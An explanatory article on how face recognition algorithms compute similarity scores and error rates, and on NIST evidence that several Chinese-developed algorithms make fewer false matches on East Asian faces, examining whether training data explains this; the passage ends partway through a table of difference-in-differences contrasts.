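# Developer origin effects in face recognition as evidence on data-driven behavior

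## How does a face recognition algorithm learn, and how are its errors measured?

A 2019 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that most of the face recognition algorithms it examined wrongly matched photographs of two different East Asian people more often than photographs of two different Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did not show this pattern.

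Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, documented this pattern. It is an example of a developer origin effect, a difference in a model's errors or behavior that is associated with the country or region of its developer. The usual explanation is that developers in China train their software on more Chinese faces. This may well be right, but a developer in Shanghai and one in Paris differ in other ways besides the photographs they use. Judging the explanation requires some knowledge of what these programs compute and what NIST counted as an error.

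### From photograph to decision

Face recognition systems do two jobs. Verification checks a claimed identity, such as whether the traveler at the gate is the person whose picture is on the passport chip. Identification searches a database for people who resemble a photograph. This section starts with verification because some identification systems repeat the same one-to-one comparison for every enrolled person and sort the results.

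A detector first finds the face in the image, and the software aligns it to a standard position. The pixels then go into a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network outputs a feature vector (also called an embedding or a template), a list of numbers of fixed length that encodes the person's identity. The networks trained in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) produce vectors with 512 entries. Each entry need not correspond to a feature a person could name, such as the width of the nose. The network in *FaceNet* (2015), an early deep learning system, already learned its representation directly from the pixels.

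The system holds one vector from the stored photograph, computes another from the new one, and calculates a similarity score from the two. The score is often the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are nearly perpendicular. Vendors define their own scales, so a score of 0.7 from one product can't be compared directly with a 0.7 from another. If the score is at or above a set threshold, the software declares that the two photographs show the same person.

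This procedure works even if the network was not trained on photos of the traveler. Grother and colleagues explain that the trained network is a generic extractor of identity information, and that it is usually used on people who were not in its training data. Its errors therefore depend on how well the features it learned from one set of people work for another.

### Two error rates and one threshold

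The system can fail in two ways, and measuring them takes two sets of comparisons. A genuine pair consists of two photographs of the same person. An impostor pair consists of two photographs of different people, compared to see whether the algorithm wrongly calls them the same person. Let $u_1, \dots, u_N$ be the scores of $N$ genuine pairs and $v_1, \dots, v_M$ the scores of $M$ impostor pairs. For a threshold $T$, NIST computes

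$$\mathrm{FMR}(T) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(v_i - T), \qquad \mathrm{FNMR}(T) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(u_i - T),$$

where $H(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The sums only count. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that score below it. Raising $T$ lowers the first and raises the second. At a border gate a false match lets an impostor through, while a false non-match delays an honest traveler, who can usually try again.

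Suppose an operator tolerates one false match in 5,000 impostor comparisons and sets $T$ accordingly, using photographs of group X. Out of 10,000 impostor pairs from group X, 2 reach the threshold, so the FMR is 0.0002. At the same $T$, 10 out of 10,000 impostor pairs from group Y reach it, so the FMR is 0.001, five times as high. Grother and colleagues use these two rates to illustrate the problem.

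A small shift in scores can produce such a gap. If the impostor scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that gives group X an FMR of 0.0002 lies 3.54 standard deviations above that group's mean. An FMR of 0.001 corresponds to 3.09 standard deviations. Group Y therefore has five times as many false matches if its curve sits 0.45 standard deviations to the right of group X's, even though the two curves largely overlap. A hundredfold gap, starting from an FMR of 0.00003, requires a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations. Real score distributions are not exact bell curves, but thresholds still lie far out in the tail, where a modest shift multiplies the number of false matches.

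A demographic differential is a difference in error rates between groups at the same threshold. In much academic work, researchers have instead chosen a separate threshold for each group, so that both have an FMR of, say, 0.0002, and then compared their false non-match rates. In the example above, this would mean a higher $T$ for group Y. The fivefold gap in false matches would disappear from the results by construction, but it would remain at the gate, where the same threshold applies to both groups.

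NIST compares groups at a fixed threshold because the vast majority of biometric systems use one. A gate with group-specific thresholds would need information about each traveler's group before making a decision. Grother and colleagues also expect that if passports from certain countries had low thresholds, a black market in stolen passports from those countries would follow. ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standard for measuring these group differences, also recommends one global threshold, and Linghu and colleagues say that testing with per-group thresholds overstates fairness.

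Vendors score similarity on different scales, so NIST cannot use one threshold for all products. For its 2019 cross-country comparisons, it ran each algorithm on about 93 million impostor pairs of American police photographs, found the lowest threshold with an FMR of at most 0.00003, and applied that threshold to every group in a different set of photographs. In *FRTE Demographics*, its continuing record of these tests, NIST still calibrates each algorithm to an overall FMR of 0.00003. Calibrating every algorithm to the same overall rate makes it possible to compare how each one's false matches are distributed across groups.

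### What training does

The weights of a new network are random, and so are its feature vectors. Training adjusts the weights using photographs labeled by identity, such as forty of person 1 and sixty of person 2. Linghu and colleagues trained on 1.3 million photographs of more than 28,000 people, going through the collection 30 times.

During training the network has a temporary extra part that treats recognition as a multiple-choice question: which of the 28,000 people is this? Each person $c$ has a center, a direction in the same 512-dimensional space. For a photograph of person $y$, let $\theta_c$ be the angle between its feature vector and the center of person $c$. A widely used loss function called ArcFace is

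$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{c \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_c}}.$$

The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, when the photograph lies much nearer to its own center than to any other. The margin $m$ makes the task harder to produce tighter clusters. With $m = 0.5$ radians, or about 29 degrees, the formula treats a photograph 40 degrees from its own center as if it were 69 degrees away. The constant $s$, which Linghu and colleagues set to 64, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in angle. After each batch of photographs, the training program computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it.

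When training ends, the developer discards the centers and keeps the network. Training compares photographs with the centers of known people, but a deployed system compares photographs of strangers with each other. The ArcFace formula includes no threshold or false match rate, so it does not require false match rates to be equal across groups.

A network trained mostly on one population might separate the faces of that population better because most of its loss comes from telling those faces apart. If most people in the training set are European, then most of the lookalikes that the network has to distinguish are pairs of Europeans, so the corrections mostly strengthen features that vary among Europeans. Features that would distinguish two Koreans reduce the loss only for the few photographs of Koreans, and a crude signal shared by all Korean faces already does much to keep those photographs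 away from the European centers.

The effect of such a shared signal on the scores can be calculated in an idealized case. Suppose every feature vector has length 1 and is the sum of a component of size $a$ that all members of a group share and an individual remainder at right angles to the shared component and to everyone else's remainder. The cosine between the vectors of two strangers from that group is then $a^2$. With $a = 0.3$ the typical impostor score is 0.09, and with $a = 0.5$ it is 0.25. A network that encodes more of what the group has in common, and less of what distinguishes its members, therefore raises the group's impostor scores, as in the example of groups X and Y.

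Psychologists explain the human other-race effect in much the same way. The effect is the tendency of people, and of some algorithms, to recognize faces of the most familiar race more accurately than others. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) reviews an account in which practice at telling apart the similar faces of one's own group develops features that maximize the differences within that group but suit other faces less well. *A specialized face-processing network* (2015) measured the spacing directly in an artificial model and found that feature vectors of faces from the race used in training lay farther apart than those of the other race. This supports the mechanism in one small model but does not establish that it accounts for the gaps in commercial products. NIST says only that displaced score distributions *can* result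 from under-representation of a group in the training images.

### Three things a developer chooses

Training data composition means which examples a model learns from and in what proportions, as distinct from how many there are. The public dataset BUPT-BalancedFace contains equal proportions of four groups, which its makers labeled Caucasian, African, Asian and Indian. Another public dataset, BUPT-GlobalFace, is deliberately unbalanced. To see how composition affects a model, a researcher can train the same network on each dataset and compare the results. But GlobalFace is also larger, so a strict test would have to equalize the size of the datasets first.

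A network's architecture consists of its layers, their sizes and how they connect. Linghu and colleagues trained IResNet50 and IResNet100, which belong to the same family, though the second has roughly twice as many layers. A developer could also use a different kind of network, such as a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another. Architecture could affect groups unequally if, for example, a shallow network had only enough capacity to learn the features useful for recognizing the majority of its training faces.

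The objective is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes, such as a loss function or a reward. ArcFace is one. *FaceNet* used another, the triplet loss, which does without centers. It takes an anchor photograph $a$, a second photograph $p$ of the same person and a photograph $n$ of somebody else, and demands

$$\lVert f(a) - f(p)\rVert^2 + \alpha < \lVert f(a) - f(n)\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the network and $\alpha$ a margin. In words, the stranger must be farther away than the second picture of the same person, by at least $\alpha$. Since the loss acts on chosen triplets, the choice of strangers matters: if they mostly come from the anchor's own group, training presses harder on differences within groups. Fashions in objectives have changed quickly. *Deep Face Recognition* (2018), a survey, describes a move from plain classification losses to losses based on distances between pairs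 or triplets, and from 2017 to margins on angles and cosines, the family to which ArcFace belongs.

All three choices affect the feature vectors, and any of them could in principle shift the impostor scores of one group. A commercial developer makes all three at once and seldom publishes them.

### Recognition and classification

Press coverage often mistakes face classification for face recognition. Classification algorithms assign a single photograph to a category, such as male or female, and related estimation algorithms output a quantity, such as age. Two well-known MIT studies found that commercial software was bad at determining the sex of Black women from photographs. Grother and colleagues object that people widely cited these results as evidence about face recognition, which the studies had not tested.

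The research literature also blurs the line between recognizing a face and classifying it. *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues, 2025) examines the same three factors as above, data, architecture and loss functions, but its experiments tested gender prediction. The two technologies can be closely related. One of the paper's models is a transformer built to produce face embeddings, with two layers added to turn the embedding into a gender label.

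Classification errors and false matches are different kinds of error. A classifier that mistakes a woman for a man has made an error about one photograph, whereas a false match involves two people, and the sex, age and origin of both affect the score. An algorithm might label the sex of every face in a group correctly and still fail to tell the members of the group apart. Results about classifiers can suggest that data or architecture matter for software that processes faces, but they do not measure how often a border gate will confuse two travelers.

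### Natural experiments and controlled retraining

A natural experiment is a comparison in which the cause being studied varies without the researcher assigning it. For example, psychologists studying the other-race effect in humans have tested people of Asian descent whom European families adopted as young children and who grew up mainly among White people. These adoptees grew up seeing different faces from other people of Asian descent, without any researcher arranging it, so the two groups could be compared. The weakness of this comparison is that adoption changes much else in a person's life besides the faces they see.

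NIST's comparison of algorithms from different countries has the same form. Developers chose their own photographs, networks and loss functions and submitted finished algorithms, which NIST ran without training or changing them. Grother and colleagues state that they did not try to explain the technical reasons for the results. The developer's country serves as a proxy for the faces in the training set, which nobody outside the company has counted. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of those faces from the effects of other differences between developers in different countries.

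Controlled retraining means training models that are alike except for one deliberately changed factor. Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) use networks this way in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* because a researcher can control every photograph a network receives but cannot systematically control the faces a person sees over a lifetime. They trained 1,224 networks with the same architecture on only White adult faces, varying the number of people and the number of pictures per person. This design isolates the effect of the amount of experience. Isolating the effect of composition would require holding the amount fixed and varying the mixture of faces. The training objective can be isolated in the same way. *CosFace* (2018), for example, compared several loss functions using the same training data and the same 64-layer network.

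If the models in such an experiment differ by more than chance variation between training runs, the changed factor caused the difference, at least for models of that kind. Linghu and colleagues trained on collections of moderate size to keep costs low and their results comparable with earlier work, and accepted lower accuracy than a much larger collection would have given. A commercial developer may train on far more photographs, so a cause isolated in a laboratory network may have a larger or smaller effect in a product that NIST tests.

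## What did government tests find about algorithms from different countries?

The developer origin effect first appeared in the results of a competition that NIST ran in 2006. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011) grouped the competing algorithms by region and compared how well each group recognized East Asian and Caucasian faces. They knew of no earlier study that had done so. Many algorithms of the time already learned from example photographs how best to represent a face, and the populations in those photographs differed between developers. The researchers therefore expected software to do best on the faces most common in its home region.

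### Thirteen algorithms combined into two

The competition was open to companies and universities anywhere in the world. Five of the algorithms came from East Asia (two from China, two from Japan and one from Korea) and eight from Western countries (four from Germany, two from France and two from the United States).

Phillips and colleagues used the part of the competition that had enough East Asian and Caucasian faces. One photograph in each pair had controlled lighting, as in a studio, and the other was taken in a place such as a corridor. They kept only people aged 18 to 35. This left 205,114 East Asian pairs, of which 4,858 showed the same person, and 3,359,404 Caucasian pairs, of which 13,812 showed the same person.

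They then merged the five East Asian algorithms into one and the eight Western algorithms into another. Since each vendor has its own scale, adding up the raw scores would have given the most weight to whoever used the biggest numbers. For a given pair of photographs, let $s_k$ be the score from algorithm $k$. The fused score is

$$s_f = \sum_k \frac{s_k - \mathrm{median}_k}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{median}_k$ is that algorithm's median score and $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of its scores from that median. Take an algorithm with a median of 0.30 and a MAD of 0.05. A score of 0.50 contributes 4 to the sum. If another algorithm has a median of 40 and a MAD of 10, its score of 60 contributes 2, and the two together give 6. Nearly all the pairs in the competition showed different people, so the median is in effect a typical impostor score,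 and $s_f$ measures how far a pair stands out from the impostors. The researchers estimated the medians and MADs from only 6,849 of about 7 million scores, to avoid tuning the formula too closely to these particular photographs.

They reported accuracy as a curve showing the verification rate at each false accept rate (the same quantity as the FMR). The verification rate is the share of same-person pairs that the algorithm accepts, or 1 − FNMR. As they had predicted, at the low false accept rates typical of security applications, the East Asian fusion was more accurate than the Western one on East Asian faces and less accurate on Caucasian faces. Accuracy was also higher overall on East Asian faces.

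The evidence is weaker than the total of three and a half million pairs might suggest. The curves start at a false accept rate of 0.0001, which means wrongly accepting only about 20 of the 200,256 East Asian impostor pairs. A few lookalikes could move that end of the curve, especially since the same photograph appears in many pairs. The impostor pairs could also differ in sex and age, which makes some of them easy to reject. The fused results combine five algorithms, so they don't show whether all five behave alike, which became important in 2019.

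### Students and algorithms on the same eighty pairs

Phillips and colleagues chose 40 East Asian and 40 Caucasian face pairs to control for sex and age and to compare software with people. Half the pairs in each set showed two images of the same person. Both faces in a pair were always of the same sex, and everyone was between 18 and 35. The pairs were of medium difficulty, meaning that roughly half the competing algorithms had judged them correctly.

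Twenty-six undergraduates at the University of Texas at Dallas took the test, 16 of them Caucasian and 10 of East Asian descent. They saw each pair for two seconds and then chose one of five answers, from "sure they are the same" to "sure they are not the same". The researchers counted the two answers on the "same" side as acceptance. If $H$ is the share of same-person pairs that a student accepted and $F$ the share of different-person pairs, the accuracy score is

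$$A' = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(H-F)(1+H-F)}{4H(1-F)}.$$

Guessing gives an $A'$ of 0.5, and perfect performance gives 1. A student who accepted 16 of the 20 same-person pairs and 4 of the 20 impostor pairs would score 0.875. $A'$ approximates the area under the accuracy curve, which the researchers used to measure the two fused algorithms.

The students showed the usual other-race effect. Caucasian students did substantially better on Caucasian faces, and East Asian students did slightly better on East Asian faces. This interaction between the students' race and the race of the faces was statistically significant (F(1, 24) = 6.15, p < 0.02). Neither group of students was significantly better overall, and neither set of faces was significantly easier.

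Both fused algorithms, including the East Asian one, now did better on the Caucasian faces. The gap was much larger for the Western fusion, so there was still an interaction between the developers' region and the faces. The two fusions' performance also differed more between the two sets of faces than the students' did.

The East Asian fusion favored East Asian faces in the large comparison and Caucasian faces in the small one, probably in part because the two were scored differently. The large comparison measured performance at low false accept rates, while the small one used the area under the curve, which averages over all false accept rates, including those too high for border control. Another analysis of the 2006 competition had also found East Asian faces easier at low false accept rates, even with demographically matched pairs, and Phillips and colleagues concluded that the low rates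 were the main source of the East Asian advantage.

The researchers offered two explanations for the Caucasian advantage in the small test. The Caucasian pairs may have been easier, since the students were also slightly more accurate on them. Or all the algorithms may have been trained on more Caucasian faces. Every research group in the comparison had taken part in an earlier exercise, the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, and had probably used its training images. The photographs in that exercise were 70% of Caucasian and 22% of East Asian people. East Asian developers might have added more East Asian faces of their own. The researchers could not check, because developers had submitted finished programs without their source code or training sets.

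The small test had 20 impostor pairs per group, so a single pair changes a false accept rate by five percentage points, and I put little weight on the size of the gaps. But in both tests, the East Asian fusion did better relative to the Western fusion on East Asian faces than on Caucasian faces.

### The cross-country test of 2019

By 2019 deep neural networks had largely replaced the methods of the 2006 competition, and NIST had far more photographs. Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs and pictures of travelers entering the country. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth and limited the analysis to 24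 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable stand-in for race.

The test most relevant to developer origin used the application portraits, which are high quality. The researchers compared every portrait in a set of 442,019 with every portrait in a second set of 441,517, with no person in both sets. They ran these 195.2 billion impostor comparisons with each of 126 verification algorithms, producing nearly 25 trillion similarity scores. NIST gives the number of people as 696,288 in its annex of detailed results. The target FMR was 0.00003, or one false match in about 33,000 comparisons.

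For each algorithm, Grother and colleagues drew a grid with the 24 countries along both sides. Each cell gives the FMR for comparisons between people from two countries, and on the diagonal both people are from the same country. Sex and age group were held constant within a grid, partly because a real impostor would look for the passport of someone of the same sex and similar age. The table below gives part of the diagonal for two algorithms, one from Imperial College London and one from the Chinese company Yitu. The rates are for men aged 35 to 50, in false matches per million comparisons, so the target is 30.

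| Both men born in | Imperial College London | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 34 | 32 |
| Russia | 21 | 19 |
| Ukraine | 36 | 32 |
| China | 1,000 | 30 |
| Korea | 1,100 | 100 |
| Japan | 890 | 140 |
| Thailand | 720 | 81 |
| Vietnam | 1,500 | 110 |
| Philippines | 1,300 | 300 |
| India | 260 | 45 |
| Nigeria | 470 | 110 |
| Somalia | 6,800 | 2,500 |

The Imperial algorithm, one of the more accurate in the test, followed the common pattern. Its false match rate was close to the target for Eastern Europeans and about 30 times the target for Chinese men. Across the study, false match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. False match rates were also high between East Asian countries. A Vietnamese man's portrait was more likely than a Polish man's to match that of a stranger from Thailand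 or China.

Yitu's algorithm almost exactly met the target false match rate for Chinese men. Grother and colleagues describe its rates within East Asia as near the target, which is fair for most comparisons between countries, but rates within a single country varied more. The false match rate was four to five times the target for pairs of Japanese men and about ten times the target for pairs of Filipino men. Among Chinese men, false matches were about 35 times rarer with Yitu's algorithm than with the Imperial algorithm. They were also 6 times rarer among Indian men and 4 times rarer among Nigerian men, but about equally common among Poles. Grother and colleagues considered the West African figures important because they prove that high rates in those populations are avoidable.

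### Which Chinese developers showed the effect

Grother and colleagues name seven Chinese developers whose algorithms had much lower false match rates on East Asian faces than was usual: Megvii, Meiya, Hikvision, Dahua, X-Laboratory, Yitu and the film academy of Shanghai University. The algorithm from Tencent's Deepsea laboratory showed a similar reduction, although it was smaller for Southeast Asian faces. Some other algorithms, such as Star Hybrid's, had lower rates only in comparisons that involved Chinese faces.

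Other Chinese algorithms, including those from Alphaface, Deepglint and SenseTime, had the common pattern of high false match rates across East Asia. Grother and colleagues count these three among the more accurate developers, so poor software does not explain the high rates. They conclude that developing an algorithm in China is not enough to prevent raised false match rates on local faces.

Alphaface and SenseTime are less clear counterexamples than the list suggests, which leaves Deepglint as the clearest of the three. A footnote to the same study also lists Alphaface among East Asian developers with *low* rates on East Asian faces, beside Hikvision, Dahua, Yitu, Tencent and the Japanese company Toshiba. The two statements refer to different sets of charts, and the researchers do not reconcile them. One of SenseTime's algorithms had high false match rates for nearly all pairs of countries,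 probably because a threshold set on mugshots did not carry over to application portraits, but its rates still differed between groups.

The study names examples but does not count how many Chinese algorithms fell into each group. Some later summaries sound more general than the evidence. In its 2019 news release, NIST first said the exception applied to some algorithms from Asian countries, then wrote that there was "no such dramatic difference" between Asian and Caucasian faces "for algorithms developed in Asia." The second statement does not fit Deepglint.

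The summaries also differ on whether the pattern reverses or only weakens. The executive summary of the 2019 study calls the effect "reversed" for a number of Chinese algorithms, and elsewhere Grother and colleagues write that rates on East Asian faces were sometimes below those on Caucasian faces. In slides from 2022, NIST also noted higher false match rates in Europe for some Chinese algorithms. Yet in the detailed discussion, rates within Eastern Europe were close to the target for many algorithms, with few exceptions, whether the developer was in China, Western Europe or the United States. In the table above, Yitu's software has about the same rate for Chinese and Polish men and higher rates for all the other East Asian nationalities. For this algorithm, at least, the gap shrank but did not reverse. NIST did not generally find that Chinese software confuses Europeans as often as Western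 software confuses East Asians.

### South Asia and Africa

Grother and colleagues checked whether South Asian developers' algorithms had lower false match rates on South Asian faces, as they should if developers everywhere did better on local faces. They looked at algorithms from Lookman and TigerIT, which they understood to come from developers in India and Bangladesh. Neither company's algorithms reached the target rate on South Asian pairs.

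This null result is only weak evidence against a universal home advantage, partly because it rests on two developers. NIST's South Asian group also consisted of people born in India, Iran, Iraq and Pakistan, so it included nobody born in Bangladesh and many people whom an Indian developer would have no special reason to have photographed. A Chinese developer's home country, by contrast, was one of the 24 countries in the test.

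The tests could hardly show whether algorithms from African developers do better on African faces, because the charts that mark algorithms by the developer's location cover 20 countries and territories, none of them in Africa. Nearly all the algorithms had high false match rates on African faces. For West African faces, the rates were between 10 and 100 times the target. For East African faces, they were often about 100 times the rate for Eastern European faces, a difference Grother and colleagues compare to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one.

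Almost every algorithm had its highest false match rate on Somali faces, including Yitu's, which wrongly matched Somali men at more than 80 times the target rate. The Imperial algorithm wrongly matched about one in 20 pairs of Somali women aged 35 to 50. Such extreme figures suggest a possible fault in the data. For example, if some people appeared in the collection under two identities, correct matches would count as false ones.

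Grother and colleagues gave three reasons for rejecting this explanation and the possibility of chance. The rate for men came from 1.7 million comparisons of 2,632 photographs of 1,974 people, a sample that was small only by the standards of this study. False matches were also common between Somalis and Ethiopians, where duplicate records are unlikely. The average similarity score between two Somalis was high, so the result did not depend on a few odd pairs. Most of the Somali women wore head coverings that left only the face visible, which might make them harder to tell apart, but the men almost never wore them. The researchers did not determine the cause.

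Some developers outside Asia also produced software with small differences between groups, at least for searching a database. In NIST's one-to-many tests, Grother and colleagues detected no demographic differences in false positives with some algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia. They also found stable false positive rates with software from Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks. These tests used American mugshots labeled by race, so they do not show how the same software would have performed on faces from the 24 countries. But they suggest that a developer's location is not a reliable guide to how a particular product performs across groups.

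### Two different measurements

The 2019 test and the 2011 study measured different things, and an algorithm can have a large gap on one measure and none on the other. The 2019 test was therefore not a repetition of the 2011 study with more data, although Grother and colleagues cite the earlier paper as having noted that the developer's location matters.

Phillips and colleagues compared accuracy at matched false accept rates, which amounts to setting a separate threshold for each set of faces. Their curves therefore show only differences in how many same-person pairs the algorithm accepts. Grother and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and compared false match rates.

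In the previous section's example, the impostor scores of groups X and Y follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and Y's average 0.45 higher than X's. Suppose Y's genuine scores also average 0.45 higher than X's, and X's genuine scores average 6 standard deviations above X's impostor scores. If each group's threshold is set to give a false accept rate of 0.0002, the algorithm accepts 99.3% of genuine pairs from each, so by the 2011 method it recognizes the two groups equally well. With one fixed threshold for both groups, Y has five times as many false matches as X and only about a quarter as many false non-matches.

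Grother and colleagues cite a real example of this, a study at the Florida Institute of Technology that found more false matches and fewer false non-matches for African Americans than for White Americans. Conversely, if Y's impostor scores are the same as X's but its genuine scores are lower, the 2011 method shows a gap in accuracy even though the false match rates at a fixed threshold are identical.

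The two studies also used different images and algorithms. In 2006 the software had to match a well-lit face to one photographed in a corridor, and the study reported results for two fused algorithms. In 2019 NIST compared high-quality portraits and reported results for each algorithm separately. NIST also used broader groups, with East Asia including Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines.

The two studies tested different generations of technology and scored them differently, yet both found an association between developer region and errors. This makes the association less likely to be a product of one method. However, the 2011 results do not show how often the early algorithms confused two strangers at a fixed threshold, and the two studies do not establish whether the size of the effect changed between 2006 and 2019.

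### Results since 2019

NIST has continued the tests under the name Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and publishes a table of demographic differences for one-to-one algorithms, with a version dated March 5, 2025. One column is especially relevant to developer origin. It divides the false match rate in East Asia by the rate in Eastern Europe, using comparisons within ten groups for each region (five age bands for each sex):

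$$R = \frac{\left(\prod_{i=1}^{10} \mathrm{FMR}_{i}^{\text{East Asia}}\right)^{1/10}}{\left(\prod_{i=1}^{10} \mathrm{FMR}_{i}^{\text{East Europe}}\right)^{1/10}}.$$

The numerator and denominator are geometric means, which suit quantities that differ by large factors. For two groups with rates of 0.00001 and 0.001, the ordinary average is about 0.0005, which almost entirely reflects the higher rate, while the geometric mean is 0.0001. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and a ratio of 10 means false matches are ten times as common among East Asians. At 0.1 they are one-tenth as common, so a true reversal of the Western pattern would give a ratio below 1.

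In the 2019 grids, the geometric mean of the six East Asian same-country rates for men aged 35 to 50 is about 35 times that of the three Eastern European ones with the Imperial algorithm, and about 4 times with Yitu's. These figures are not from the current table, which covers women and other ages, but they show how far apart two accurate algorithms could be on such a measure. Regional averages also hide differences between countries. Yitu's ratio of 4 includes Chinese men, whose rate is level with the Eastern European mean, and Filipino men, whose rate is ten times as high.

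The table lists algorithms by name and submission date but doesn't give the developer's country. Anyone using it to test for a developer origin effect has to look up where each company is based and decide how to handle companies that develop software in several countries. Many developers have submitted more than one algorithm, and two versions from the same company provide little independent evidence about its region. A fair comparison would use one recent algorithm from each developer and include the spread of ratios within each country as well as the averages.

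Algorithms still vary enormously on other summary measures. One of NIST's measures divides the false match rate of the worst-affected group by the geometric mean across all groups. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, a trade report from July 2022, gives a range from slightly over 6 to more than 300, depending on the algorithm. Even the algorithm with the lowest ratio therefore had one group with about six times the typical false match rate. The corresponding ratio for false non-matches was almost always between 1 and 2. The groups combine region with age and sex, so these ratios do not isolate differences by race or national origin.

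NIST has also extended its demographic testing to database searches. In NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, slides last updated in December 2025, one algorithm has a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

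These factors depend on the database as well as the software. A false match is more likely when the database contains more people who resemble the person in the photograph. NIST's database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false positives grow roughly in proportion to the number of women from the same region, dividing by group size reduces the East Asian factor from 200 to about 60 and raises the West African one from 19 to about 50. This correction is rough, because false positives stop growing proportionally when they are frequent and some people had several photographs in the database, but it shows why NIST warns against applying the published factors to other databases.

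NIST also redrew the regions for these searches. East Asia now covers China, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, but not the Southeast Asian countries included in the 2019 study. South Asia now includes Bangladesh and excludes Iran and Iraq, which would allow a better test of Indian and Bangladeshi developers than in 2019.

The number of developers has also grown. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported more than 350 algorithms in the one-to-one test and listed Cloudwalk (China), Paravision (United States) and Innovatrics (Slovakia) among the most accurate. Developers from several regions thus achieve high overall accuracy. However, Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that demographic disparities persisted in NIST's September 2026 update even as the ranking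 of developers changed.

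## Does the pattern show that training data is the cause?

Anyone who explains the developer origin effect by training data has to let the developer's country stand in for the faces in the training set, which NIST did not see. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Some algorithms developed in China have much lower false match rates on East Asian faces than is usual for algorithms developed elsewhere.
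2. Developers in China train on a larger share of East Asian faces.
3. A network separates the faces of a population better when a larger share of its training photographs show that population.
4. Nothing else about these algorithms would lower their false match rates on East Asian faces in particular.
5. So the composition of the training data caused the lower rates.

The 2019 tests support the claim about false match rates. Researchers can test whether the mix of faces in the training data matters by retraining networks. But Chinese developers' training data is mostly secret. The argument that training data causes the pattern also requires ruling out every other difference between developers, which people who make the argument seldom mention.

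*The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (2022) makes a typical version of this argument. It cites the low rates of many Chinese algorithms as an indication that how developers build an algorithm and where its training data comes from play an essential role in performance. It then considers only the datasets.

Grother and colleagues are more careful, but not consistently. In their summary, they call the developer's location a proxy for the racial makeup of the training data, without qualification. In their recommendations, they write that training data, "or perhaps some other factor intrinsic to the development," can reduce particular gaps in false matches. They list "Analyze cause and effect" among the things they did not do. Under the charts that mark algorithms by country, they warn that some multinationals do their research in other countries and that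 "Training data likewise may originate elsewhere." In a statement reproduced in Boing Boing's *NIST confirms that facial recognition is a racist, sexist dumpster-fire* (2019), Grother repeated that the study did not explore cause and effect, then called the results "an encouraging sign" for more diverse training data.

The 2011 study had the same limitation, because Phillips and colleagues wrote that they had "no direct knowledge" of how much developers had trained their algorithms on faces of different races. They called their explanations for the effect tentative but maintained that the effect was real.

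### A difference in differences

Yitu's algorithm had about 35 times fewer false matches among Chinese men than Imperial College London's. Part of that could reflect a better algorithm, whatever faces it had learned from. A difference in differences compares the gap between two groups under one condition with the same gap under another, here the gap between Chinese and Polish men with each of the two algorithms. Let $F_{I,g}$ and $F_{Y,g}$ be the false match rates of Imperial's and Yitu's algorithms for pairs of men from country $g$. The contrast is

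$$D_g = \log_{10}\frac{F_{I,g}}{F_{I,\text{Poland}}} - \log_{10}\frac{F_{Y,g}}{F_{Y,\text{Poland}}}.$$

Anything that multiplies an algorithm's false match rate by the same factor for every group cancels out of the ratio between two groups' rates. Grother and colleagues print the rates as logarithms, so subtracting them gives the logarithm of that ratio. For men aged 35 to 50, Imperial's algorithm has −2.99 for China and −4.47 for Poland, a difference of 1.48, which means false matches are 30 times as common among Chinese men as among Polish men. Yitu's has −4.53 and −4.49, a difference of −0.04, which means they are 0.9 times as common. The contrast between the two algorithms is 1.52, so Imperial's ratio is $10^{1.52}$, or about 33, times Yitu's.

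The table repeats the calculation for other countries, always with Poland as the baseline.

| Both men born in | Ratio to Poland, Imperial | Ratio to Poland, Yitu | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30 | 0.9 | 33 |
| Vietnam | 44 | 3.4 | 13 |
| Korea | 32 | 3.1 | 10 |
| Thailand | 21 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Japan | 26 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| India | 7.8 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Pakistan | 4.8 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Philippines | 38 | 9.1 | 4.2 |
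| Nigeria | 14 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Ghana | 18 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Mexico | 21 | 11 | 1.8 |
| Russia | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

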